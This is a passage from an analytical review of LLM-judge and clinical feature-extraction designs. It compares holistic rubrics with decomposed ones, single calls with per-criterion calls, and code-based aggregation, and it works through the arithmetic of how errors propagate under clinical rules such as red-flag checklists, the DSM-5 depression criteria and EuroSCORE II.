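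The large gap on HarmBench may also come from how refusals are scored. The original rubric gives a refusal 0 regardless of anything else in the response. A weighted sum has no such override, so a refusal could still collect points on other subcriteria. Clinical rules contain overrides too. A patient with neither low mood nor loss of interest does not meet the criteria for major depression, however many other symptoms are present. A designer can write that condition into code exactly, but tuned weights can only approximate it.

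### How far the result carries over to clinical features

For these reasons, the decomposition result is weak evidence about features that clinicians have defined and tested. The Ottawa rule and the DSM-5 criteria came from medical research and expert panels, and their rules for combining features are fixed in advance. The RAND result is more useful as a warning against asking a model to invent the features and then tuning their weights on artificial patients.

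The list-of-items method more closely resembles feature agents. In BioTAQ, biologists wrote the items, each item got its own call, and the score was a simple count. The three smaller or cheaper models did better with separate calls, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric. Most of these differences are well within the margin of error for 48 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement, from 0.263 to 0.155, is the clearest. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, which fits the headache study's results with long single prompts.

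List length may also matter. On BioTAQ, whose lists run from 1 to 22 items, the error of the list-of-items method fell as the lists grew, but the longest lists had only one question each. The RAND summary therefore recommends the single rubric by default and keeps separate calls as an option for small models or long lists. It recommends checking separate calls against the single rubric before using them. On TwistDNA, separate calls did worse with every grader, and GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.038 to 0.086.

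The way experts produced the reference standard also affects which design looks better. A BioTAQ score is by definition a count of items, so counting items is the right procedure. The essay graders gave one overall grade, so a decomposed system has to estimate how they weighed each quality. A PHQ-8 total resembles the BioTAQ score, but a specialist's opinion on whether a headache is dangerous is more like the essay grade, and a system that only counts flags may miss what the specialist considered.

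### What the model breaks down

A model that compares a text with a standard can break either one into separate items. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how much it matters which one is broken up. The judge model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

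Zhang compared four designs, each using one call. In candidate-side decomposition, the model lists the claims in the candidate and checks each against the reference. In reference-side decomposition, it lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers them. The bidirectional design does both. In the holistic design, the model gets a short rubric that includes correctness and completeness, and an instruction not to list claims.

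One test question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch started on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the first date. With candidate-side decomposition, Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing false and answered "supported". With the holistic and reference-side designs, it answered "partially supported", the correct label under the study's rules.

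The bridge question comes from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that need answers with several parts. Accuracy on 400 ASQA answers was as follows:

| Judge model | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% | 90.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% | 75.50% |
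| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | not tested | not tested |

The holistic design beat candidate-side decomposition by 7.25 to 15.5 points, and almost all of the gap came from partially supported answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these with candidate-side decomposition, 46.5% with the holistic rubric and 87% with reference-side decomposition. The main candidate-side prompt, unlike the holistic one, did not mention completeness, but adding it did not raise accuracy when Zhang tried this in a smaller test. Accuracy with Opus stayed at 78%, against 88% to 94% for three holistic prompts.

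A clinical checklist resembles the reference-side design because the list of red flags exists before the patient arrives, and the model looks for each one in the note. A candidate-side version would list the findings in the note and ask which were worrying. It could deal with the fever and the stiff neck, but nothing would prompt the model to mention the missing eye examination. Zhang's results therefore support the argument that omissions can be detected only by comparison with a complete standard. They also show that a checklist can be that standard, so they don't favour an unstructured overall judgement over a good list of features.

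The parallel has limits. Zhang made the partial answers by keeping half of a known list, so reference-side decomposition tests almost exactly the property that defines the label. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete, it went from the most accurate of the three designs compared to the least accurate. Reference-side decomposition can also be too strict. On answers models had written freely, it accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers as complete, although some probably did have gaps. A clinical system with the same tendency might report so many "not documented" findings that doctors stopped reading them.

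Candidate-side checking did well where the error was a false statement. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric with all four judges. On ASQA, the bidirectional design, which combines both checks, was less accurate than reference-side decomposition alone. It also used 71% to 74% more tokens than the holistic rubric, while reference-side decomposition used 28% to 29% more.

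### One call for the rubric or one per criterion

All of Zhang's designs use a single call, so they can't show whether separate calls help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this directly. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three inexpensive models from 2026 identically worded criteria, either all in one request that returned a verdict for each criterion (an itemised single call) or in a separate request for each criterion.

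The test covered 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from separate calls to one call, so a positive number means the single call was more accurate.

| Test set | Material | Criteria per text | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | chemistry answers | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench | chatbot replies on health | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
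| ELLIPSE | learners' essays | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| FED-Turn | dialogue turns | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue | whole dialogues | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | assistant replies | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| LFQA | long answers | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| USR-TC | dialogue replies | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC | dialogue replies | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Of the 27 differences, 16 were small enough for the researchers to count the two methods as equal, and 7 were inconclusive. The other four were statistically distinguishable from zero. The single call did better in two of them, both on the essays, and worse with Luna on LFQA and Gemini on HelpSteer2. Only the essay gains remained statistically distinguishable from zero after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

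Part of Luna's improvement may come from less severe grading, since it graded the essays 1.28 levels too low on average with separate calls and 1.05 too low with one call. With one call, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Without the essays, Luna and Gemini were 0.5 and 0.7 points less accurate overall with the single call, but both differences were compatible with zero.

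HealthBench is the only medical set, but with two criteria per text it barely tests a long checklist. RiceChem is closer in structure to the seven red flags, with nearly seven yes/no questions per text about whether an answer contains particular points. Each of the three models did about as well on RiceChem when it judged the questions together as when it judged them in separate calls. For this kind of task, separate calls therefore have no clear accuracy advantage with current models.

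A test on clinical text also supports judging features together. May, Greß and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract 14 variables, such as metastases and survival time, from letters about lung cancer patients. Accuracy was 99.8% when the model extracted one variable at a time and 99.5% when it extracted all 14 together. The letters were synthetic, and other models had written them around those same 14 variables, so the task was probably easier than reading real notes. Both methods also scored so close to 100% that the test had little room to show a difference.

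### Cost and failed calls

May and colleagues needed 46.3 minutes to process 40 letters one variable at a time, and 3.7 minutes with all the variables together. Running the separate calls in parallel can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Splitting the task raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.82 times as much with Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini and 1.23 times with DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from generated text, and the models had to reason about and explain each criterion in either design. Luna's and DeepSeek's providers also charged less for the instructions that every request repeated.

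Hospital notes could make the difference larger, because a patient's record can be far longer than the texts graded on a multi-level scale, none of which exceeded 1,114 words. The test placed the criterion before the text, so Luna's provider charged for the whole text again in nearly every request. Putting the note first and the feature definition last would let a provider reuse the processed note, which should make seven feature agents cheaper.

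The argument about failed calls is weaker than it first appears, because a failed separate request loses one verdict while a failed whole-rubric request loses all of its verdicts. With DeepSeek, 9 of the 5,003 separate requests failed, losing 9 verdicts. Five of the 1,021 whole-rubric requests failed, losing 24 verdicts, and two more verdicts were missing or duplicated in replies that otherwise worked.

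A visible failure is easy to repair by running the call again, but in the separate-call test, the software recorded three of the nine failures as "unmet", the same value as a real negative verdict. A headache system with this flaw would record a crashed meningismus call as a normal neck finding. Separate calls create more opportunities for this error, and any design needs a distinct value for "no answer".

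### Keeping the record in a single call

A single model call can produce the same itemised record that supporters of feature agents value, with seven verdicts and quotations for the headache patient. The model can also consider the fever and the stiff neck together, and the prompt can include an eighth row for anything else that seems worrying.

Zhang's prompts asked for the label first and the lists of claims afterwards. The lists can justify the label, but they are not intermediate outputs, because the model has already given its answer. A clinical prompt should ask for the feature verdicts first, and the system can then apply the aggregation rule in code.

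The main weakness of having one model judge every feature together is that its verdict on one feature may depend on which other questions are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, calls this rubric interference. In its HealthBench test, which used up to ten criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain much of this, since the models tested gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same evaluation.

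This dependence differs from the link between fever and a stiff neck. The fever is in the note whether or not the prompt includes a question about it. Adding a question about papilloedema, or moving meningismus from second place to sixth, gives the model no information about the patient and shouldn't change the verdict. An itemised call can therefore benefit from real links between findings and still make errors because of irrelevant links between questions.

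Interference doesn't prove that separate verdicts are more accurate, because two methods can disagree on many cases and still be right equally often. That would fit the small accuracy differences in Rao and Callison-Burch's test. But if rewording one feature changes the verdicts on the others, oversight is harder because the developer has to retest the whole list after every edit. The Peking University and Tencent team trained models to make their joint verdicts match their own separate ones. On HealthBench, this raised the share of fully matching conversations from 22% to 34% for Qwen3-8B but left Qwen3-32B at 36%.

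Another option is to make separate calls and then give one model both the verdicts and the original text. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, used this design to judge search results. Four calls graded a passage for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, and a fifth chose the final label after receiving the grades, the query and the passage. Farzi reports that this ranked search systems better than direct grading did, and argues that the split is particularly useful for smaller models. In a clinical version, the last call could consider the fever and the stiff neck together. But a ranking of search systems averages over many passages, so individual errors can cancel out, whereas a patient's care depends on a single label. The final label would also no longer follow from the feature verdicts by a fixed rule.

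## The case for letting software combine the findings

A model that returns a final label both finds facts in the patient's record and applies a rule to them. On the third view, the model should only find the facts, and code should apply the rule. For the headache patient, the model returns seven verdicts, and one line of code returns "urgent" if any of them is "yes". For depression, the code applies the five-of-nine rule, including its condition about core symptoms. An engineer can test the code on every possible input, because seven yes/no verdicts have only 128 possible combinations and nine have 512. The verdicts can come from one itemised call or from seven feature agents, so this view is compatible with either side of the dispute about separate calls.

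### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, and the formula was at least as accurate in every study. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies.

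The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this pattern arises because experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at integrating it. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

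The formula doesn't need finely tuned weights. Dawes compared ways of using psychology graduate students' test scores, college grades and college selectivity to predict how professors would later rate them. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, though that figure rests on only 23 students. A regression formula reached 0.38, and adding the three standardised measures with equal weights reached 0.48. Regression weights are unstable unless there are some 15 to 20 cases per predictor, which is one reason a plain count such as "five of nine" can work well.

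A formula also applies an expert's weighting the same way each time, whereas the expert's judgement varies with context and irrelevant details. As a result, a formula that imitates one expert usually predicts better than that expert does. Dawes cites a study in which this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) applies Dawes's result about equal weights to the design of new checklists. Language models propose yes/no rules, and ordinary code tests them on patient records and keeps a few, each worth one point. The checklist for mortality in cystic fibrosis has four rules and labels a patient high-risk at two points. The RAND study also used a model to write criteria but tuned their weights on artificial samples, whereas this method selects criteria using the outcomes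 of real patients.

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the formula. Medicine has many facts that are likewise too rare to be in a formula but important enough to override it.

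Evidence from emergency medicine is also less favourable to formulas. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* reproduces the abstract of a review of 171 studies of decision aids. The reviewers found 21 direct comparisons with doctors' judgement, and the aid was superior in 2. The two literatures probably conflict less than they seem to, because Dawes's claim covers cases where the expert and the formula work from the same coded inputs, while a doctor at the bedside can also use information the aid leaves out.

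All of this research concerns people. Language models need to be tested separately to see whether they also find facts well but combine them badly.

### Eleven models and a spreadsheet

Ferreira Santos and colleagues ran such a test with the SCORE2 formula. A senior cardiologist wrote 30 outpatient notes of 100 to 200 words, and eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each one in Portuguese and in English. The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 between 0.97 and 0.99, but were much worse at assigning the final risk category (low-to-moderate, high or very high). Weighted kappa for the category ranged from 0.40 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.69 for GPT-4o, and ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

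The researchers then entered the values the models had extracted into a spreadsheet version of SCORE2 for the 20 patients eligible for the formula. For these patients, the models' own categories had kappas between 0.15 and 0.61. The recalculated categories had kappas between 0.85 and 0.90, so which model had read the note made little difference once the spreadsheet did the calculation. GPT-5 Nano's kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.61 to 0.90.

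The models' percentages were off by 1.2 to 3.2 points on average, usually too low, and the models often chose a category that did not match their own percentage. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a percentage for every eligible note, and 22% to 33% of their categories contradicted it. The paper reports a much worse result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose category and percentage matched in only 15 of 40 outputs. But that model gave a percentage in only 18 of the 40, so most of the apparent contradictions are probably missing percentages.

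The comparison favored the spreadsheet, which had the SCORE2 formula and the age-specific thresholds built in. The prompt contained neither, so the models had to recall both from training. The gain therefore reflects both exact arithmetic and access to the right formula, and a model with the formula in its prompt or a calculator to call might have closed much of the gap. The recalculation was also an unplanned analysis of 20 invented patients, and most of the confidence intervals run from about 0.7 to 1. The unequal access to the formula matters less for a hospital, which already has the formula and has no reason to make a model recall it.

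The study does not support separate agents. Its itemised single call already extracted the risk factors so well that separate calls could have improved almost nothing. There was more room for improvement with "risk modifiers", such as obesity or a family history of early heart disease, where F1 fell to between 0.58 and 0.82. SCORE2 doesn't use those as inputs, so the mistakes did not affect the recalculated score.

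### Real hospital records

Discharge letters are harder to read than invented notes of 200 words. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 255 patients at a Berlin heart centre. For 179 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, six models had to work out CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score for stroke risk, and HAS-BLED, a score for bleeding risk. Both are simple sums of points. For 76 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve, the target was EuroSCORE II, the estimated risk of dying from heart surgery. Two cardiologists independently scored every component without seeing the treating doctors' scores, and a third settled their disagreements.

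The table shows averages over the three scores and, except in the first row, over the six models. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the same scale as kappa. The root mean squared error is a typical distance from the true score that gives large errors extra weight.

| Method | Calls per score | Guidance in the prompt | Who or what calculates | Alpha | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctors, in routine care | none | none | doctor | 0.31 | 1.34 |
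| Model alone | one | reference to the original publication | model | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieval | one per component | passages found in the literature | code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline | one per component | definitions written by experts | code | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The large rise in alpha, from 0.39 for the retrieval method to 0.78 in the last row, came with the expert definitions. Both methods used a separate call for each component and the same kind of code, so splitting the task and calculating in code don't by themselves explain the rise. HAS-BLED, for instance, counts hypertension only when systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg, and models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. The pipeline's prompts also named indirect evidence to look for, such as a recent blood-sugar test that implies diabetes when the letter doesn't mention it. Wu and colleagues'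 headache agents also needed definitions before they did well. Neither study shows whether separate calls are necessary, and Roeschl and colleagues did not test a single call with all the expert definitions followed by code.

They did isolate the arithmetic. When a model worked alone, it reported both the components and the total, so the researchers could recompute the total from the model's own components. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc the two agreed more than 97% of the time with every model. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models matched in at most 15.8% of cases. That score takes a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics and converts it into a probability:

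$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n)}}$$

A small error in the sum can change the estimated risk substantially. If the correct sum is −3.0, the risk is 4.7%. A mistaken sum of −2.3 gives 9.1%, which moves the patient from the middle risk group (4% to 8%) to the highest. Code therefore makes a regression formula much more accurate, but adds little accuracy to a rule like "any one present" or "five of nine".

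Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sixth model, calculated EuroSCORE II far more consistently than the others, and better models will presumably weaken the argument from arithmetic further. The argument from auditing is more durable. A considerable share of Gemini's totals still did not follow from the components it had listed, so a reviewer who found every component correct could not have explained those totals.

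The comparison with doctors favors the pipeline less than the paper's title suggests, because the doctors' scores came from busy routine care and only about 20% of the atrial fibrillation patients had a documented HAS-BLED score. Roeschl and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure doctors at their best. Still, routine care is what patients get. Among 142 patients with a documented stroke score, the pipeline running on DeepSeek-R1 identified 11 who should have been recommended blood thinners based on their true score but had not been. It missed two others, whom their doctors had also missed.

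Even here, the rule involved more than arithmetic. The cardiologists who set the reference standard assumed normal values for missing blood tests and converted "moderately impaired" heart function to an ejection fraction of 35%. A scoring program needs conventions like these, and choosing them is a medical decision. Code also could not make up for a vague component. The pipeline was weaker on the NYHA class, which grades how far heart failure limits a patient's activity, and the cardiologists also agreed least on components of this kind.

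### Writing the rule as a program

Someone also has to write the rule, and psychiatric manuals are long. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) used a language model to translate the criteria for four mood disorders into Datalog, a language in which a program is a list of logical rules. The criteria came from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The program takes a patient's symptoms, their duration and any past episodes, and returns a diagnosis.

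They tried it on 30 hypothetical patients. GPT-4o's program, without corrections, was right on 22, as many as when GPT-4o diagnosed the patients directly. The other two models' programs did much worse than the models did directly. Llama's program was right on 9 and Llama itself on 19. A faulty rule in code produces the same error for every patient it fits. Llama's program counted symptoms against an arbitrary threshold and labelled 25 of the 30 patients bipolar I, although only 9 had it.

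Kim and Wang then corrected GPT-4o's program, and the corrected version got all 30 right. They added 57 lines to the original 107 and removed 10. Most of the work went into mixed episodes, in which manic and depressive symptoms occur together. GPT-4o had defined a mixed episode as a manic episode plus a depressive one, which is circular, because the manual excludes both manic and depressive episodes when the symptoms fit a mixed episode better. The other, shorter correction dealt with the manual's requirement of a "history of" certain episodes. GPT-4o's final rules had applied that phrase literally and ignored the patient's current episode.

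Two of the patients show the effect. They have the same five depressive symptoms for the same number of weeks, but one has had a depressive episode before and the other has had an episode of hypomania, a milder form of mania. The correct diagnosis is recurrent depression for the first patient and bipolar II for the second. The uncorrected program counted only the past episodes, so it returned a single depressive episode for the first and no diagnosis for the second. A person who knows the manual could find this fault by reading the rules, without running any cases.

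The perfect score of 30 out of 30 mostly shows that Kim and Wang's two programs agree. The reference diagnoses came from another program that they had written by hand and checked against the manual, and they made the corrections themselves. The patients were also described by coded symptoms with exact durations, which real notes rarely supply, as the depression interviews showed.

### A model that seemed to beat the formula

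One study appears to contradict the case for code. In *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, Garin, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) calculated EuroSCORE II scores in two ways for 231 patients in Fribourg, Switzerland. In one, code applied the official formula to variables extracted from each patient's file. In the other, a language model received the file and the complete formula and did the calculation itself. They report that the model's scores were closer to the reference, at 1.42 percentage points below it on average, compared with 1.88 for the code, and that the model's absolute error was 1.54 points lower than the code's.

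The reference score explains much of this. It was the score recorded at the time by the hospital's Heart Team, the specialists who choose the treatment, and Garin and colleagues did not have experts score the patients again. EuroSCORE II is defined by its formula, so code that applies the formula correctly can differ from the recorded score only if the inputs differ or the recorded score is wrong. Garin and colleagues suggest that the model may interpret ambiguous inputs, such as "poor mobility", more as the team did. If so, the model's advantage came from reading the file, and a pipeline could keep that advantage by asking the model about mobility and using code to calculate the score. In Berlin, the scores that doctors had recorded were often far from the recalculated ones, so recorded scores are a doubtful test of whether a calculation is correct.

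The claim about absolute error is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The best of the tested models had a mean absolute error of 5.38 points, yet the Heart Team's average score was only 4.35%. A program that returned 0% for everyone would have had an error of 4.35 and beaten them all. For the code, the confidence interval around the average difference implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points if it covers all 231 patients, and this puts a ceiling on its mean absolute error:

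$$\text{MAE} \le \sqrt{1.88^2 + 3.9^2} \approx 4.3$$

The code was closer than any of the models on these numbers. The same calculation gives the model's differences a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, so its smaller average difference probably came from large errors in both directions that partly cancelled. The study is poor evidence that models calculate better than formulas.

### Cases outside the rule

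Garin and colleagues' other result is a better argument against relying on code. The Heart Team also judged each patient's surgical risk, taking into account frailty, the anatomy of the heart's arteries and the patient's wishes. A fixed rule that called patients high-risk when EuroSCORE II exceeded 8% agreed with the team's high-risk judgements only 50% of the time. GPT-4o, which received a written summary of the case and the treatment guidelines, agreed 90% of the time, and 82% when the summary also included the EuroSCORE. The code applied its rule correctly, but the team used different and much broader criteria. The study did not follow up the patients, so it doesn't show whether the team was right.

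Code cannot weigh an atypical case. An elderly patient with meningitis may have no fever or stiff neck and just seem drowsy. All seven red flags are marked "no", and the program returns "not urgent". Yes/no verdicts also discard near misses, so a patient with four clear depressive symptoms and three borderline ones gets the same label as a patient with only four clear symptoms. When a patient is this close to the diagnostic threshold, one wrong verdict changes the diagnosis.

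Software that combines the findings also carries forward any errors in them. In Fribourg, the scanning software sometimes rendered a checkbox as "x Yes x No". Although the prompt said to report missing data as missing, all twelve models that Garin and colleagues tried for extraction recorded a positive finding instead. The system counted 208 patients with high blood pressure, while manual checking found 170. A program that adds a point for high blood pressure would have added it for the extra patients too, and without a written rule for contradictory entries, it would not have flagged the problem.

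The hardest requirement is noticing when the rule doesn't apply. SCORE2 is for people aged 40 to 69 without conditions such as diabetes or established heart disease, but the formula alone will still return a percentage for a 36-year-old. Code can handle the exceptions listed in the guideline if the model extracts them. This would have helped in the SCORE2 study, where six of the eleven models sometimes withheld the formula because of conditions that are not exceptions. Recognizing an unlisted exception, such as the broken leg, still requires a reader with some discretion.

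Giving a model that discretion introduces errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared 55% of the eligible cases exempt from SCORE2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32.5%. The recalculation that produced kappas of up to 0.90 avoided these errors because the researchers already knew which 20 patients were eligible. In a working system where the model judged eligibility first, more than half of Sonnet's eligible cases would never have reached the calculator. It is safer to let code apply the listed exceptions and have the model add a separate note when something else in the record casts doubt on the rule. The calculated label stays unchanged, and a doctor decides whether the case is a real exception.

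## When errors in single features cancel and when they multiply

Whether a wrong verdict changes a patient's label depends on the aggregation rule and the patient's other features. The arithmetic is simplest when errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one feature doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. The calculation uses each agent's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of absent features for which it answers "no").

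### Any one present

Suppose each of the seven red-flag agents has a specificity of 95% and their errors are independent. A patient with no red flags gets the right label only if all seven agents answer "no", which has a probability of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. The other 30% of such patients get a false alarm. Because a single false "yes" is enough to cause one, each feature added to the list raises the false-alarm rate. To keep that rate at 10% with seven features, each agent would need a specificity of about 98.5%.

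By contrast, a missed flag matters less when the patient has others. If a patient has two true flags and the agents catch each one 80% of the time, they miss both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the system detects 96% of such patients. It detects 99% of patients with three true flags, such as the 52-year-old woman, but only 80% of those with one. That last figure rises to about 85% if it includes patients who get the right label only because another agent gave a false "yes". The published headache cases had about one flag each, so most patients like them would get little protection from the other agents.

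A developer can therefore raise every agent's F1 score and still get more false alarms. Suppose each flag is present in 14% of patients, roughly the rate in the headache cases. An agent with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.76. A new prompt that raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 93% increases F1 to 0.77, but if all seven agents change this way, the false alarm rate among patients without red flags rises from 30% to 40%. That may be acceptable if the extra flags caught are dangerous, but the developer can't see this trade-off from the individual agents' F1 scores.

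### Five of nine

A counting rule lets opposite mistakes cancel. Take nine symptom agents, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and leave aside the condition about core symptoms. For a patient with exactly five symptoms, let A be the number of symptoms the agents miss and B the number they wrongly report. The system counts 5 − A + B symptoms, so it misses the diagnosis only when A is larger than B. This happens 29% of the time. The same calculation for other patients gives:

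| True number of symptoms | Correct label | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no major depression | 0.1% |
| 2 | no major depression | 2% |
| 3 | no major depression | 9% |
| 4 | no major depression | 29% |
| 5 | major depression | 29% |
| 6 | major depression | 9% |
| 7 | major depression | 2% |
| 9 | major depression | 0.1% |

Each agent is wrong 10% of the time, so the rule makes the system less accurate than a single agent for people at the threshold and far more accurate for people away from it. The system's measured accuracy therefore depends on who is in the test set. In a study of healthy volunteers and severely depressed inpatients, the system will look excellent, but it may do badly in a clinic where many patients have four or five symptoms.

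The diagnosis can also be correct when some of the symptom verdicts are wrong. All nine verdicts are correct for only 39% of patients (0.9⁹). Among patients with exactly five symptoms, missed and invented symptoms cancel in about 10% of cases, so the count is still five and the diagnosis is correct.

Restoring the core-symptom condition adds an "any one present" rule to the symptom count. If a patient has low mood but still enjoys things, the diagnosis depends largely on the low-mood verdict, even if the patient has seven other symptoms.

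### Sums and shared bias

For a score such as the PHQ-8, the error in the total is the sum of the errors in the items. Suppose each of n items has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the total contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_1 + \dots + e_n) = ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2 = ns^2\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

If eight items each have an error standard deviation of s = 0.8 points and the errors are independent, the total has a variance of 8 × 0.64 = 5.12 and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The standard deviation would be 6.4 points if all eight errors always moved together, but independent errors partly cancel. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r = 0.3, the variance is 5.12 × 3.1 = 15.9 and the standard deviation is 4.0 points. For a patient with a true total of 14 and roughly normally distributed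 errors, this correlation raises the chance of scoring below the threshold of 10 from about 2% to about 13%.

If separate calls lowered the correlation between errors on eight PHQ items as much as they lowered halo in Sunkavalli's essay audit, from 0.31 to 0.16, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 4.0 to 3.3 points. This is only a rough estimate of the possible gain, because essay grades may not behave like symptom scores and a residual is not quite the same as an error against an expert label.

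The formula covers errors that average out to zero. If the agents also share a bias and score every item b points too high, the total is nb points too high, and none of it cancels:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (nb)^2 + ns^2\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

A bias of a quarter of a point per item would be hard to notice in any single verdict, but over eight items it adds 2 points to the total.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured such a bias on checklists. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers contained each of ten points. Across the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, and nearly all the errors were absent points marked as present. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, which raised the average total by 0.46 points. With pass marks from four to seven points,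 4% to 10% of the pass/fail decisions were wrong. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few definitions might have removed much of the bias.

The effect can be large in essay grading. Sunkavalli's most lenient and most severe models differed by 219 points on the 1,000-point scale, an average of 44 points on each of the five skills, which are scored in steps of 40. Repeating the calls made the scores steadier but no less biased. Subtracting the average bias, estimated from 100 essays that people had graded, helped much more. With one severe model and a pass mark of 600, this reduced the share of all essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Another 16% then wrongly passed, because subtracting an average doesn't remove the model's errors on individual essays. A clinic would need its own expert-scored patients to make a similar correction.

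### What routing removes

With an orchestrator, a true flag has to pass two steps, so its recall is a product:

$$\text{recall for a feature} = \text{routing recall} \times \text{agent recall}$$

Routing recall is the share of true flags for which the orchestrator calls the agent. Agent recall here is the share of those calls that return "yes". If routing recall is 90% and agent recall is 80%, the recall for the feature is 72%. Compared with a system that runs every agent, the chance of detecting a patient with one true flag falls by 8 percentage points, from 80% to 72%, while the chance for a patient with two falls by about 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

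In exchange, the orchestrator can prevent false alarms. If it calls an agent for only 20% of absent flags, and the agent wrongly confirms 5% of those, the false-positive rate for each feature falls from 5% to 1%. Over seven features, the share of flag-free patients with at least one false alarm drops from 30% to about 7%. This filtering may explain part of the precision gain in the headache study by Wu and colleagues.

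The two factors are not usually independent. If the orchestrator and the agents run on the same model, the flags that the orchestrator overlooks may be ones that the agent would have missed anyway. In the example above, if this were true of every flag lost in routing, recall for the feature would stay at 80%. Routing would also filter out fewer false alarms, because the orchestrator would tend to call agents for the absent flags that they wrongly confirm. A developer can check for this overlap by running all seven agents on a sample of notes and seeing which correct "yes" verdicts the orchestrator would have prevented.

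With a counting rule, routing losses act as a shared bias. Each symptom agent that doesn't run counts as a "no", so the losses can only lower the total.

### When mistakes coincide

Correlation between errors is not always harmful. In the extreme case, all the agents whose features are present make their mistakes on the same patients, and so do all the agents whose features are absent, while each agent's error rate stays the same as before.

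| Rule and patient | Wrong label, independent errors | Wrong label, fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven, no flags | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of seven, two flags | 4% | 20% |
| Five of nine, five symptoms | 29% | 10% |
| Five of nine, nine symptoms | 0.1% | 10% |

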